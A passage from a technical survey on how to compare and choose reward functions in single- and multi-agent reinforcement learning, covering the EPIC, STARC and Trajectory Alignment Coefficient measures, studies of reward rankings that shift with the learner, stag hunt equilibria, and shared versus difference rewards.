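EPIC's theory assumes that the task never ends. An episode that ends must therefore be treated as continuing in an end state that gives a reward of 0 at every step. Leaving this state out can reverse the answer, as the earlier five-step example shows. In that example, reward function B gives 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, while A gives 10 at the goal and 1 on every other step.

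On the steps that occur during an episode, A equals 0.9 × B + 1. EPIC ignores the factor and the constant, so if the coverage contains only those steps, the distance is 0. But a team that reaches the goal at step T earns 10γᵀ under B and 20 − 10γᵀ under A. Every team's return under A is 20 minus its return under B, so the two rewards rank all teams in opposite orders. EPIC gives the correct distance of 1 once the end state is included with enough coverage.

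Two reward functions can therefore agree on single steps but disagree about whole behaviours. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning rewards from preferences, warns about this and reports how well rewards rank both single steps and whole policies. On one benchmark, a rival method's reward had a rank correlation of −0.167 over policies, which is slightly worse than no correlation.

### STARC and the objection to EPIC's bound

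Suppose the best and worst possible teams differ in return by 0.1, and a designer loses 0.1 by optimising the wrong reward. The designer has ended up with the worst possible team, but EPIC's bound compares the loss with ‖R_M‖₂, which may be far larger than 0.1. For example, a reward of 1,000 for a move the environment never permits, such as teleporting to the goal, raises ‖R_M‖₂ without changing any team's return. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) object to the bound on these grounds in *STARC*. They argue that the loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst possible returns, max J_M − min J_M, and prove that no bound of this kind holds for EPIC.

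Their own family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), meets that requirement. The first step again canonicalises each reward, but it removes one more harmless difference. If a push moves a box half the time, paying 1 for every push has the same expected effect as paying 2 when the box moves and 0 when it doesn't. STARC treats the two as equal. One formula that does this is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

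where the environment draws the next state S′, and V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random, collects from s onwards. The second step divides the result by its size, which removes scaling. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

A STARC distance is 0 if and only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For larger distances, suppose that R_A ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

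J_M(π₁) − J_M(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_M − min J_M) × (distance),

where U depends on the environment but not on the rewards. The distance also gives a lower bound. If it is large, there are two policies for which following R_A costs a correspondingly large share of the available reward. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC offers no such lower bound, since it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy alike.

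To test this, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC measure that computes size and distance the same way. With a different combination of size and distance computations, the correlation for EPIC's canonicalised rewards fell to 0.052.

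Estimates of STARC distance are rough in larger environments. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it should have been 0, but the sampled estimate was about 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward that also favoured a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward. These estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would think the shaped copy was a bad reward. Reports of sampled distances should therefore include a shaped copy of the true reward as a baseline.

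A STARC distance is also specific to one environment, while an EPIC distance stays the same when the environment's dynamics change. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. Both have the same best path when every move succeeds, but if the walker can slip, only one makes a detour worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27 in both cases. A designer who plans to use a team in conditions that differ from training might reasonably prefer EPIC.

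### Several agents

Both measures are defined for a single decision-maker, and Skalse and colleagues list the multi-agent setting as future work. There appears to be no published extension to Markov games, based on a brief search that found only the EPIC and STARC papers.

When agents share a reward, the team can be treated as a single agent that chooses joint actions, so STARC's mathematics applies unchanged. Real agents usually see only part of the state and can't carry out every joint policy. STARC's upper bound still covers the joint policies they can carry out, because it holds for every pair of policies. The lower bound may fail, because the two policies that would demonstrate a loss may require information the agents don't have.

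Comparing reward functions is harder when each agent has its own reward. The distance between the two reward functions can be 0 for every agent even though the ranking of teams by total return changes, as happened earlier when one agent's reward was multiplied by 10. The team's total can also fall sharply when the distances are small but not 0. Suppose agent 1 chooses among three options worth 1.00, 0.99 and 0 to it, and agent 2 receives 10 if agent 1 takes the first option and nothing otherwise. A second reward function values agent 1's options at 0.99, 1.00 and 0 and leaves agent 2's reward unchanged. The Pearson distance between agent 1's two rewards is only 0.009, but agent 1 now takes the second option, and the team's total under the original rewards falls from 11 to 0.99. Agent 1 loses only 0.01 of its own original reward, so a separate regret bound for each agent would not account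 for nearly all of the team's loss.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC and STARC need a reward function that stands for the task. Often a designer has only a task metric computed at the end of an episode, or an expert who can say which of two episodes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this case, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A trajectory is the record of one episode. The user ranks some trajectories, computes each one's return under the candidate reward, and counts how many pairs come out in the same order:

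TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ the number that tie only in the user's ranking. The result runs from −1 to 1.

If each team in the three landmark-covering snapshots from the first table holds its position for a whole episode, the reward ranks the teams in the reverse order of landmarks covered, so TAC is −1. Under a pass-or-fail metric that requires full coverage without contact, all three teams fail, so they tie and the formula gives 0/0. TAC is undefined for such a metric unless the sample includes some successes.

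A driving example by Muslimani and colleagues shows why comparing single episodes isn't enough. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. An expert would put these in the same order, so TAC is 1. A driver who succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this driver above the parked car, and most people wouldn't. If this driver is added to the comparison, five of the six pairs agree and one is reversed, so TAC drops to 4/6, or 0.67. The reward puts the three outcomes in the right order, but its penalty for crashing is too small relative to its reward for success. A comparison of teams should therefore rank their average results over many episodes.

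Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change its TAC. Adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it either in tasks that never end, provided that the items in each pair share the same distribution of starting states. Two episodes of Simple Spread usually start from different positions, but replaying the same starting positions for every team meets this condition.

The evidence that TAC helps designers is encouraging but limited. In the first study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw TAC. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained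 on the rewards of the six people who saw TAC landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. With groups this small, one or two skilled participants could account for much of the difference.

### Judging rewards without training on them

Training is the slowest part of any comparison, so researchers have begun to use TAC in its place. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write many candidate rewards for a racing game in which a full training run takes about ten days. It then uses TAC to discard the candidates that agree least with earlier preferences, and trains drivers only on the rest. A second model compares the new drivers on video and adds its preferences to the earlier ones. There are no preferences at the start, so the filter can't help in the first round.

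Ma and colleagues score each clip by its average reward per step, because clips differ in length and a race resembles a task without an end. In tasks that do end, this average could hide a faulty reward function. In the five-step example, finishing under reward A averages 15/6 = 2.5 per step and never finishing averages 1, so the averages rank the teams correctly. But the learner maximises the return, which is higher for never finishing (20) than for finishing (12.26).

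In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used only TAC to evaluate their method, which learns a reward from preferences between imagined episodes. They tested it on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, tasks for which they knew the true reward. They took 500 trajectories from successive stages of training a policy on that reward, and checked whether each candidate reward ranked them correctly. On one of the two insulin objectives, their method had a TAC of 0.84, compared with 0.21 for a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same detailed description.

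Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give two reasons for not training a policy on each candidate reward: the amount of training required, and that TAC examines the ranking of all trajectories, while a trained policy shows only what ranked highest. Both reasons are fair, but all 500 trajectories come from policies that were learning the *true* reward. A policy trained on a candidate reward may behave entirely differently, as Mirage's did, and the sample would not show how the candidate ranks that behavior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to produce aligned rewards, and that whether those rewards can train policies is a separate question.

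TAC also counts every reversed pair equally. Five teams make ten pairs, so reversing one pair gives a TAC of 0.8. Swapping the two worst teams doesn't change which team the designer chooses, but swapping the two best could mean choosing a team that succeeds 60% of the time over one that succeeds 95% of the time. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly objects that ranking accuracy, the usual test for the rewards that train language models, doesn't account for the different effects that different errors have on training.

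Short clips cause another problem for human rankings, because people judge an unfinished episode partly by what they expect to happen next (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*). For example, people will probably prefer a clip in which a chess player captures a queen, even though the only goal is to win. Ranking complete episodes by the task metric avoids this problem.

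| Measure | What the user must supply | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Both reward functions, and distributions over states, actions and transitions | Behaviour outside the coverage; loss relative to the reward available |
| STARC | Both reward functions, samples from the environment, and the value of a fixed policy | Other environments; what individually rewarded agents do to one another |
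| TAC | One reward function, and a ranked set of episodes or team averages | Behaviour missing from the set; how much each reversal costs |

### A condition that makes a return gap informative

A designer who wants to infer better task performance from a higher return can get there with a weaker assumption than exact agreement. Suppose that, for every joint policy π that might matter, the return under A stays within ε of a straight line in the task metric:

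|J_A(π) − (a × M(π) + b)| ≤ ε, with a > 0.

Take two teams, π₁ and π₂. The return of π₁ is at most a × M(π₁) + b + ε, and the return of π₂ is at least a × M(π₂) + b − ε. Subtracting gives

J_A(π₁) − J_A(π₂) ≤ a × (M(π₁) − M(π₂)) + 2ε.

If the gap on the left is larger than 2ε, then M(π₁) is larger than M(π₂) by at least (gap − 2ε)/a. Statement (d) from the previous section therefore holds under this condition. If both teams are scored with A and A's team scores more than 2ε higher, it also does the task better.

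The same assumption limits what an imperfect learner can lose. Let π_L be the team it finds, with a return within δ of the best available under A, and let π_M be the team with the best task metric. Then

a × M(π_L) + b ≥ J_A(π_L) − ε ≥ J_A(π_M) − δ − ε ≥ a × M(π_M) + b − δ − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle one holds because π_M cannot beat the best return under A. Cancelling b and dividing by a gives

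M(π_M) − M(π_L) ≤ (2ε + δ)/a.

For example, let M be the success rate, and suppose J_A stays within ε = 2 of 50 × M − 60. A team with a return of −20 succeeds between 76% and 84% of the time, and one with −27 between 62% and 70%. The gap of 7 exceeds 2ε = 4, so the first team's success rate is higher by at least 6 percentage points. A team with a return of −23 succeeds between 70% and 78% of the time. This range overlaps with the first team's, so the gap of 3 is too small to show which team is better. If the best possible return is −12 and the learner reaches −18, then δ = 6 and the learner's success rate is at most (4 + 6)/50, or 20 percentage points, below the best achievable.

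Neither adding a constant to every return nor rescaling the reward changes this bound.

The condition can also show that a reward guarantees nothing. In the three landmark snapshots, the average reward was −0.18 with no landmarks covered and −0.41 with all three. Let M be the fraction covered. For any positive slope a, the line rises by a between these two teams while the reward falls by 0.23, so 2ε must be at least a + 0.23. The possible loss, 2ε/a, is then more than 1, which is the full range of M. Teams trained on the official reward may still do well, but their returns alone can't rule out that they will do badly.

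### Why ε is hard to establish

A researcher can sometimes get ε from a proof. If A is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, M is the return under the original reward, and every episode lasts T steps, then a = 1 and ε is at most γᵀ times the largest potential. With γ = 0.95 and potentials of up to 5, this bound is 1.39 for T = 25 and 0.0002 for T = 200. In a game as small as the climbing game, a researcher can list every joint action instead.

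Otherwise the designer has to estimate ε by measuring J_A and M for a collection of teams and fitting a line. The largest deviation from the line is only a lower limit on ε, since ε has to cover every relevant team and the collection may not include the worst one. Mirage would have passed this test on random and expert episodes, with an estimated ε close to 0.

Noise adds to the difficulty. A success rate near 50%, measured over 100 episodes, has a standard error of 5 percentage points. In the numerical example, where a = 50, that error equals 2.5 units of return, which is more than ε. Accurately measuring a single team's deviation would take thousands of episodes.

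The hardest part is deciding which teams are relevant. The set has to include the team that training will produce, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Training selects for high J_A, and a team can have a high J_A because it does the task well or because J_A overstates M for that team. An ε that held for a hundred hand-written or half-trained teams may therefore fail for the fully trained team, so the designer has to measure M again on that team.

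## Checking whether learning reaches the behaviour the proof assumes

A reward function can agree perfectly with the task metric and still train a team that fails at the task. In Simple Spread, a reward of 1 for covering every landmark and 0 otherwise ranks teams exactly as the success rate does (discounting aside), so the ε of the previous section is 0. But a learner that receives only zeros gets no signal about which behaviour is better, so its shortfall δ from the best available return can be as large as that return. Proofs about optimal policies assume that δ is 0. A real learner's δ depends on its algorithm, settings and training budget as well as on the reward function, so a reward that trains good teams with one learner may train bad ones with another.

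### Ranking 5,196 reward functions

The most thorough test of this comes from Booth and colleagues, who trained a single agent on thousands of reward functions in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some moves. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it removes hunger for one step. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step and lasts until the agent drinks. The task metric is fed steps, the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

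Each reward function consists of four numbers, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]. In this notation, the metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded the combinations that plainly favoured sitting at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions.

They trained a Q-learning agent ten times on each reward function. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated return of every action in every state. They then ranked the reward functions by the task metric and repeated the experiment with a different discount factor or learning rate (the size of the learner's adjustments). For 107 reward functions written by human experts, they also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN estimates returns, like Q-learning, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly.

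Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, using the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The last column below converts τ to the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, assuming no ties.

| Learners compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
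| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

Most of these figures are close to chance. A designer who tested all the reward functions with one learner and then switched to another would have to repeat almost all of the testing. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted when it beats an alternative with the learners the designer used for testing but loses to that alternative over a wider range of learners.

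### Why the rankings change

The reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] looks odd but agrees with the metric. Thirst strikes with a probability of 0.1 on any step, so the agent is free of thirst on 90% of its fed steps on average. Each of those steps gives 1.1 more reward than any other step. If M is the expected number of fed steps in an episode, the expected undiscounted return is

−200 + 0.9 × 1.1 × M = −200 + 0.99M,

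which is a straight line in the metric with no error at all. With γ = 0.8 the agent averaged between 43 and 51 fed steps per training episode. With γ = 0.99 it averaged between 2.5 and 10. These ranges come from 1,000 further training runs, so luck can't explain the gap.

One possible explanation is the size of the returns the learner has to estimate. Hunger that never ends has a discounted return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 in one case and −5 in the other. If the estimates start near 0, they take much longer to fall to −100 than to −5. Until they do, rarely tried actions look better than they are. The constant −1 doesn't affect how the reward ranks behaviour in an episode of fixed length, but it may still make learning much slower.

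Changing γ can also change the best policy, in which case poor performance doesn't mean that learning failed. The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] came second at γ = 0.99 but did very badly at γ = 0.5. It gives a hungry agent 0.05 less per step when the agent isn't thirsty. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. At γ = 0.5, all the future meals together are worth about 0.03 at the moment of drinking, which is less than the 0.05 the agent loses on the next step, so even a perfect learner would stay thirsty. The low correlations between discount factors therefore reflect both failed learning and changes in the best policy. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, and the τ for that comparison is also only 0.11.

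Noise must also account for some of the disagreement. With only ten runs per reward function, even two batches of runs with the same learner wouldn't agree perfectly. Booth and colleagues don't include a same-learner baseline in their table of correlations. They did retest the leading reward functions 1,000 times each to check whether the best ones for one setting really beat the top three from another. This held in 16 of 18 comparisons.

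Both exceptions involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at γ = 0.99. In the retests, it did at least as well as the original winners at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. It equals the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 per step, and the metric itself was the best of the 107 reward functions for both PPO and A2C. So a reward that follows the metric closely may be a safer choice than the correlations suggest, at least in a task where an agent can learn from it. But [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] clearly lost to [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] when the learning rate rose to 0.25.

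The algorithm can matter even more than the settings. Over 5,000 training episodes, the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced 232,055 fed steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose this case because the gap was so large. In 30 further runs, the gap shrank to roughly 139,000 against 15,000, which is still a ratio of about nine to one.

The experiments cover one agent in one small domain. The metric also counts fed steps over all of training, so a reward function that leads to slow learning but an excellent final policy scores badly. Rankings might be more stable if they were based only on the final policy.

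### Experts who design for one learner

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could see the task metric during training.

To check the reward functions separately from the learners, the experimenters computed the best policy for each one directly, using the discount factor the participant had chosen. They counted a reward function as valid if this policy scored as well on the task metric as the best policy for the metric itself. 83% of the submitted reward functions were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had failed to encode the task.

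One participant submitted the rewards [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. These give an agent 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which it can mostly get by standing at the water and drinking. Even on the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away, and the agent's chance of reaching it before thirst returns is then 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Staying at the water therefore gives a higher return than going for the food. When choosing their rewards, 83% of participants had considered how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

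Even among the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Experts counted as having overfitted if one of their earlier attempts beat their final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode, with DDQN, PPO or A2C. One participant tried a reward function that produced 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, then submitted one that produced 1,031.

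That criterion is generous because it requires a better result with only one of the three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the algorithms instead, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfitted. Both tests replaced each expert's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, so some of the rejected reward functions may have been right for the learner the expert used. They could still perform poorly if copied into a project with a different learner.

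In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 15 said they judged their latest reward function by plotting a performance metric during training. Six said they plotted the return from the reward function they were changing, so the curve could have risen because the reward changed, not because behaviour improved. Respondents could choose several answers, so some of the six may also have looked at a performance metric.

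Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learner. The learner's version can then change with the algorithm while the task's version stays fixed for evaluation. Muslimani and colleagues reduced the risk in another way when deciding which of two reward functions trained better policies. They trained three algorithms on each, with six learning rates, three exploration rates and ten random seeds, and averaged the results. This takes 540 runs per reward function, which is practical in a small grid world but in few other settings. The average is also less useful to a designer who has already chosen one learner.

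Overfitting can also distort comparisons between algorithms. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) uses Simple Spread to compare MAPPO and IPPO, which are multi-agent versions of PPO, with a method whose agents learn additional rewards of their own. All three receive the same hand-written bonuses, including 0.5 for each covered landmark, "to ensure fair comparison". Using the same bonuses puts the methods on a common scale but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since MAPPO could win only because the bonuses happen to suit it.

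### Rewards that suit one stage of training

The best reward function can change even while the algorithm and its settings stay the same. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with small sets of candidate rewards, some written by language models. Their method makes copies of a partly trained agent, including its value estimates and optimiser state, and briefly trains each copy on a different candidate. It then uses the same task measure for every copy to find which did best. Because all the copies start from the same point, differences in earlier experience can't affect the result.

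On a simulated robot-manipulation task with rare successes, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a dense reward for partial progress, but later ones consistently favoured another reward. Wu and colleagues therefore trained some agents on the dense reward first, then switched them to a reward closer to the task.

| Training schedule (8 runs each) | Peak success rate | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
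| Task-like reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Dense reward, then a switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Dense reward, then a switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |
| Short warm-up, then the task-like reward with shaping based on the agent's old value estimates | 0.314 | 0.036 |

The reward closest to the task did worst when the agent trained on it from the start. No one could have predicted this from a proof about optimal policies, because such a proof doesn't involve the agent's current skill. The table doesn't show whether the switch was necessary, since no agent in it kept the dense reward throughout.

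Wu and colleagues caution that runs varied a lot and that no single warm-up was best for every set of candidates. The short warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards from a language model, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. Short comparisons are also biased against rewards that take longer to help.

If the best reward depends on what the agent can already do, a designer could keep adjusting the reward as the agent learns. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) develops both fixed rewards and rewards that an expert adapts to the learner's current policy. Adaptation makes cumulative rewards even harder to compare, since the scale changes during a single run. It may also make learning less stable. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as an unresolved question.

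All of this evidence concerns single agents.

### When the other agents are learning too

In a team, each agent's teammates are part of its environment, and they change as they learn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *M3HF* (2025), which trains teams with human feedback, says it causes problems with both stability and scale.

The climbing game shows how it can lead a team to settle for a lower payoff than it could get. In the payoff table in the first section, agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. When agent 1 plays A, the pair receives 0, 6 or 5, depending on whether agent 2 plays A, B or C. Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. Agent 1 then earns (0 + 6 + 5)/3 = 3.67 on average from A, −7.67 from B and −6.33 from C, so it moves to A. Agent 2 earns −6.33 on average from A, −5.67 from B and 1.67 from C, so it moves to C, and the pair receives 5. But once agent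 1 plays A, agent 2 does better with B, which gives 6. Once agent 2 plays B, agent 1 also does better with B, which gives 7. Neither agent can now improve the payoff by changing its action alone, so the pair stays at 7 although 11 is available.

Every move in this sequence was the best reply to what the other agent was doing at the time. A proof that compares the best possible returns of two reward functions would use the return of 11.

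Algorithms designed for teams can fail in a similar way. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested QMIX on a game in which two agents receive a reward of 8 if both choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. QMIX gives each agent its own value estimates and combines them so that a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's. It estimated the value of the best joint action at −7.76 instead of 8, and chose a joint action with a reward of 0.

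This happens partly because the agents rarely try the best joint action. Suppose both have settled on another action, and each picks one of the three at random 10% of the time. The chance that both pick the first action on a given step is (0.1/3)², or one in 900. The chance that exactly one does is 58 times as high. The learner therefore receives 58 penalties of −12 for every reward of 8, and it fits its estimates mostly to the penalties.

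Zhang and colleagues changed the exploration instead of the reward, by having agents track the highest return each action has led to and try promising actions more often. They report better final returns and win rates in matrix games, a predator-and-prey task and StarCraft battles. So when two reward functions give different results with an ordinary QMIX learner, the difference may come from how well each function suits the learner's exploration.

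### A stag hunt in which the larger reward does worse

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They can catch the stag only together, while a hunter who chooses hare gets a reward of 2 whatever the other does. The task is to catch the stag, and a designer is considering two reward functions.

| Reward to a hunter | Both hunt stag | Hunts stag alone | Hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
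| B | 6 | −4 | 2 |

Reward function B has the higher maximum. Both reward functions have the same two equilibria in which each hunter sticks to one choice (both hunt stag, or both hunt hare), and both rank the three outcomes in the same order for a hunter. A test that compares only that order would find no difference between them.

Let p be the probability that the other hunter goes for the stag. Under A, hunting stag is the better choice if

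4p + 1 × (1 − p) > 2, which means p > 1/3.

Under B, it is better if

6p − 4 × (1 − p) > 2, which means p > 0.6.

If both hunters start at p = 0.5, stag is worth 2.5 under A, which is more than hare, and 1 under B, which is less. Suppose that at each update both hunters change p by 0.1 times the advantage of stag over hare, keeping p between 0 and 1. Under A, p rises from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81, 0.95 and then 1, so the trained hunters always catch the stag. Under B, p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0, so they never catch it.

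In this example B's hunters end up with a return of 2 each and A's with 4, so a designer who looked at the training curves would choose correctly. Adding 5 to every entry of B would change that. The entries become 11, 1 and 7, none smaller than the corresponding entry in A, so any given pair of hunters earns at least as much under the new reward as under A. The threshold is still 0.6, because the constant is added to both choices, and the hunters still end up with hare. But they now earn 7 each, compared with 4 for A's hunters, so a designer comparing returns would wrongly choose B. If both pairs were scored under B plus 5, the hunters trained on A would earn 11 each and those trained on B would earn 7.

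The starting point also matters. If small updates follow the rule above and the hunters start with different probabilities p₁ and p₂, the sum p₁ + p₂ moves away from twice the threshold. Pairs whose sum starts above that value end up hunting stag, and pairs below it end up hunting hare. With random starting probabilities, 78% of pairs learn to hunt stag under A and 32% under B. B can therefore train a good pair, but it needs a higher starting sum, whether by chance or because the designer sets it.

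Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because it is best for both hunters. In a game like this, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better one against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. Under A, the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but under B, the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

### The same reward with different learners

A learner's update rule can determine which of several such equilibria the agents reach. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a stag hunt with two stages. Under log-linear learning, agents choose better replies more often, with some noise, and they settle on hare as the noise shrinks. Another rule, designed to find payoff-dominant outcomes, leads them to stag in the same game with the same rewards.

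Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, compared two kinds of learner in a stag hunt over a grid of 441 starting points. Ordinary policy-gradient learners, which adjust their policies to raise their own return, reached cooperation from 27.0% of the starting points. Learners that also took into account how their behaviour would affect the other agent's next update reached it from 42.6%.

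Shcherbinin and colleagues then tested the parts of the update separately, with 100 runs of each version. Agents that considered only their effect on the other agent's learning achieved the full gain, while those that considered only the effect on their own future learning gained nothing. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners cooperated successfully in 8% of runs and learners with the full update in 37%.

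The results with neural networks are much weaker. On an Overcooked layout that forces agents to coordinate, the median return was 0 for every version. The version that considered only the other agent's learning had the highest average, at 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary learners, but nearly all of the 4.77 came from a single run out of 25, which reached 117. Shcherbinin and colleagues call the signal fragile and note that the ordinary learners found cooperation more reliably. It isn't clear that methods like this will help in larger tasks.

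Rewards for behaviour that no trained team would show can also influence the result. In one of the games in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), the stag chases the nearest agent. While the agents are still moving at random, the chased agent often meets the stag alone and is hurt. Even agents that care about their partner's reward then learn to avoid the stag. The reward for a joint catch hardly matters if the agents never experience one. For the same reason, a designer who knows that shaping preserves the equilibria still doesn't know which one the team will reach.

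### The missing multi-agent experiment

The Hungry Thirsty experiments appear to have no multi-agent counterpart. A search for studies ranking many reward functions by a task metric across several multi-agent algorithms found only smaller comparisons.

The closest study is *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (Han, Zhang and Meng, 2025). It compares an ordinary traffic reward, a version with the average reward subtracted, and a new reward based on changes between successive states. The experiments used three algorithms (MAPPO, QMIX and a multi-agent form of Q-learning with neural networks) and varied the share of autonomous vehicles on the road. The paper reports that the new reward did best on traffic efficiency and safety. This suggests that a good reward can keep its lead across algorithms, but three reward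 functions are too few to show how stable reward rankings are in general.

*Multi-agent Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2022) compares four reward functions for agents that adjust the settings of an optimisation program while it runs. It uses one learning algorithm and reports average ranks, where 1 is best. The reward function with the worst rank on the training problems (3.11) came second on the test problems (2.47). It seems that rankings can change with the problem as well as the learning algorithm, although four reward functions are again limited evidence.

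Rankings of reward functions are probably at least as sensitive to the learner in teams as in Hungry Thirsty, because agents in a team face every problem a single agent does, plus shifting partners and competing equilibria. This is a guess that an experiment could disprove, for instance by showing that teammates make up for one another's slow learning.

### Telling a bad reward from a failed search

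When a team does badly, a designer needs to know whether to change the reward function or the learner. In a small game, the designer can compute the best policy directly, as Booth and colleagues did for their experts' reward functions. In a larger game, the designer can start training from a team that already does the task well, perhaps a hand-coded team, and see whether it still does it well after training.

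Under reward B, two hunters who start with a 90% chance of hunting stag gain 10 × 0.9 − 6 = 3 by choosing stag over hare, so they keep doing it. The reward can therefore sustain the right behaviour, even though the learner failed to find it from p = 0.5, and better exploration or a different start may be enough to fix that. But the reward function itself has to change for the team that earned 1 for every step before its goal. Even if that team starts by heading straight for the goal, a learner that explores enough will discover that staying away earns 20 instead of 12.26.

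## Choosing between shared, individual and contribution-based rewards

When a team fails to find the behaviour that its reward function favours, one remedy is to change how rewards are assigned to the agents. The most common reward comparison in multi-agent learning is between shared, individual and difference rewards.

### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

If the team's job is to keep targets in view, a designer can count the targets in view at each step and give every agent that number as its reward. The reward then matches the goal exactly, but an agent can't tell from the reward whether its own action affected the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

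When a team shares one reward, an agent needs more tries to identify its better action as the team grows. For a rough calculation, suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, one of which is worth 1 more to the team, and each teammate's contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent tries each action n times in a team of N, the difference between the two average team rewards has a standard error of √(2(N − 1)/n). For the true difference of 1 to be twice that error, n must be 8(N − 1), which is 24 tries of each action in a team of four and 200 in a team of 26. Dividing the reward by N doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the noise equally. If each agent were rewarded only for its own contribution, this noise would disappear.

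Limited vision adds to the difficulty. Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* that an agent that sees only its surroundings may be unable to tell a reward it earned from one that others earned out of its sight. Some agents then become "lazy", contributing little while they collect rewards for their teammates' work.

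### Difference rewards

A difference reward removes much of this noise. Let G be the team's score. Agent j receives

D_j = G(s, a) − G(s₋ⱼ, a₋ⱼ),

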